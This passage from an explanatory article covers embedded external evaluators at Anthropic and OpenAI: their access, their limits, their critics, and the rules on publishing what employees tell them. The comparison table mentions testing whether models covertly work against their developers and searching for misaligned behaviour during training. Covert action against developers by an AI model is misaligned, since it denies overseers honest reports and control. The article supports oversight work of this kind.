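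OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations, which it introduced in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their terms vary a great deal:

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Anthropic can remove customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model design |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI approves which staff they may talk to |
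| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run, a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; it may not publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models, including during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

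thezvi welcomes the four agreements but points out that none of them covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. The missed warnings of May and June were failures of exactly that kind, so an evaluator with these terms might have documented the agents' behaviour and had no mandate to ask why nobody stopped the test. METR's work at Anthropic does include safety practices.

Seven weeks before signing with OpenAI, Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that meaningful testing requires access equivalent to an employee's, a higher standard than the OpenAI arrangement meets. Apollo calls the arrangement a pilot and secured the right to explain its limits publicly. OpenAI defends the arrangement by saying that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

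Anthropic's arrangement also has critics. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and would struggle to keep up with the reading. Anthropic had compared the evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside big banks, but Krell replied that banks get whole teams with rotating staff. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face said that access is not enough without expertise and tests that others can repeat, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

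### What evaluators may do with what employees tell them

Anthropic wants its staff to be as open with METR as with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

At OpenAI, Apollo's team can talk freely only with employees the company has approved, though it can ask to speak to more people. If anyone else contacts the team, it has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). None of the four organisations can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that interviews with employees matter because "they help you find your blind spots".

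Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or there is independent proof. There is a reasonable case for this rule, because employees can be mistaken, and a report that repeated every rumour would be unfair to the company and of little use to readers. An evaluator who hears that a team skipped a test can also look for the test results, whereas a journalist usually has to find a second source.

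The rule works much better for observations than for opinions. A claim like "We turned the monitor off in May" can be checked against a log. Without access to Slack, Apollo may find no record to support a claim like "Most of my team thinks this model is unsafe", and OpenAI has little reason to attest to it. Reports from embedded evaluators may therefore contain good evidence about what a company did but very little about its staff's fears.

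Even when Apollo discloses a refusal, readers will find it hard to interpret. Suppose Apollo wants to publish ten things it heard from employees. It proves four itself, and OpenAI attests to three but declines to attest to the other three. Those three could be false, confidential or embarrassing. Publishing the number of requests and refusals would at least show how much was missing.

Asking for attestation also tells OpenAI that somebody raised the matter. If only a few approved employees could have known about it, managers may guess who it was. The month before, OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers who, according to thezvi, had all been closely involved with METR's investigation of the attack. Their former colleagues may now tell an approved evaluator only what a manager would be happy to confirm. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*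 (2026) objects more generally that an investigation is not independent if the company being investigated has the final say on much of it.

Severin Field needed no company's permission to invite researchers to ordinary interviews or to quote them anonymously, and participants could give opinions that their employers would never have endorsed. But he could not check what they told him about their companies. A reporter with a leaked document can check some of what a source says about a company, but at greater risk to the source.

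An evaluator with METR's access at Anthropic could choose staff at random from the directory, interview them in confidence and compare their factual claims with the company's records. Anthropic would have to agree not to ask who said what, and the evaluator would need to publish how many people refused to be interviewed.
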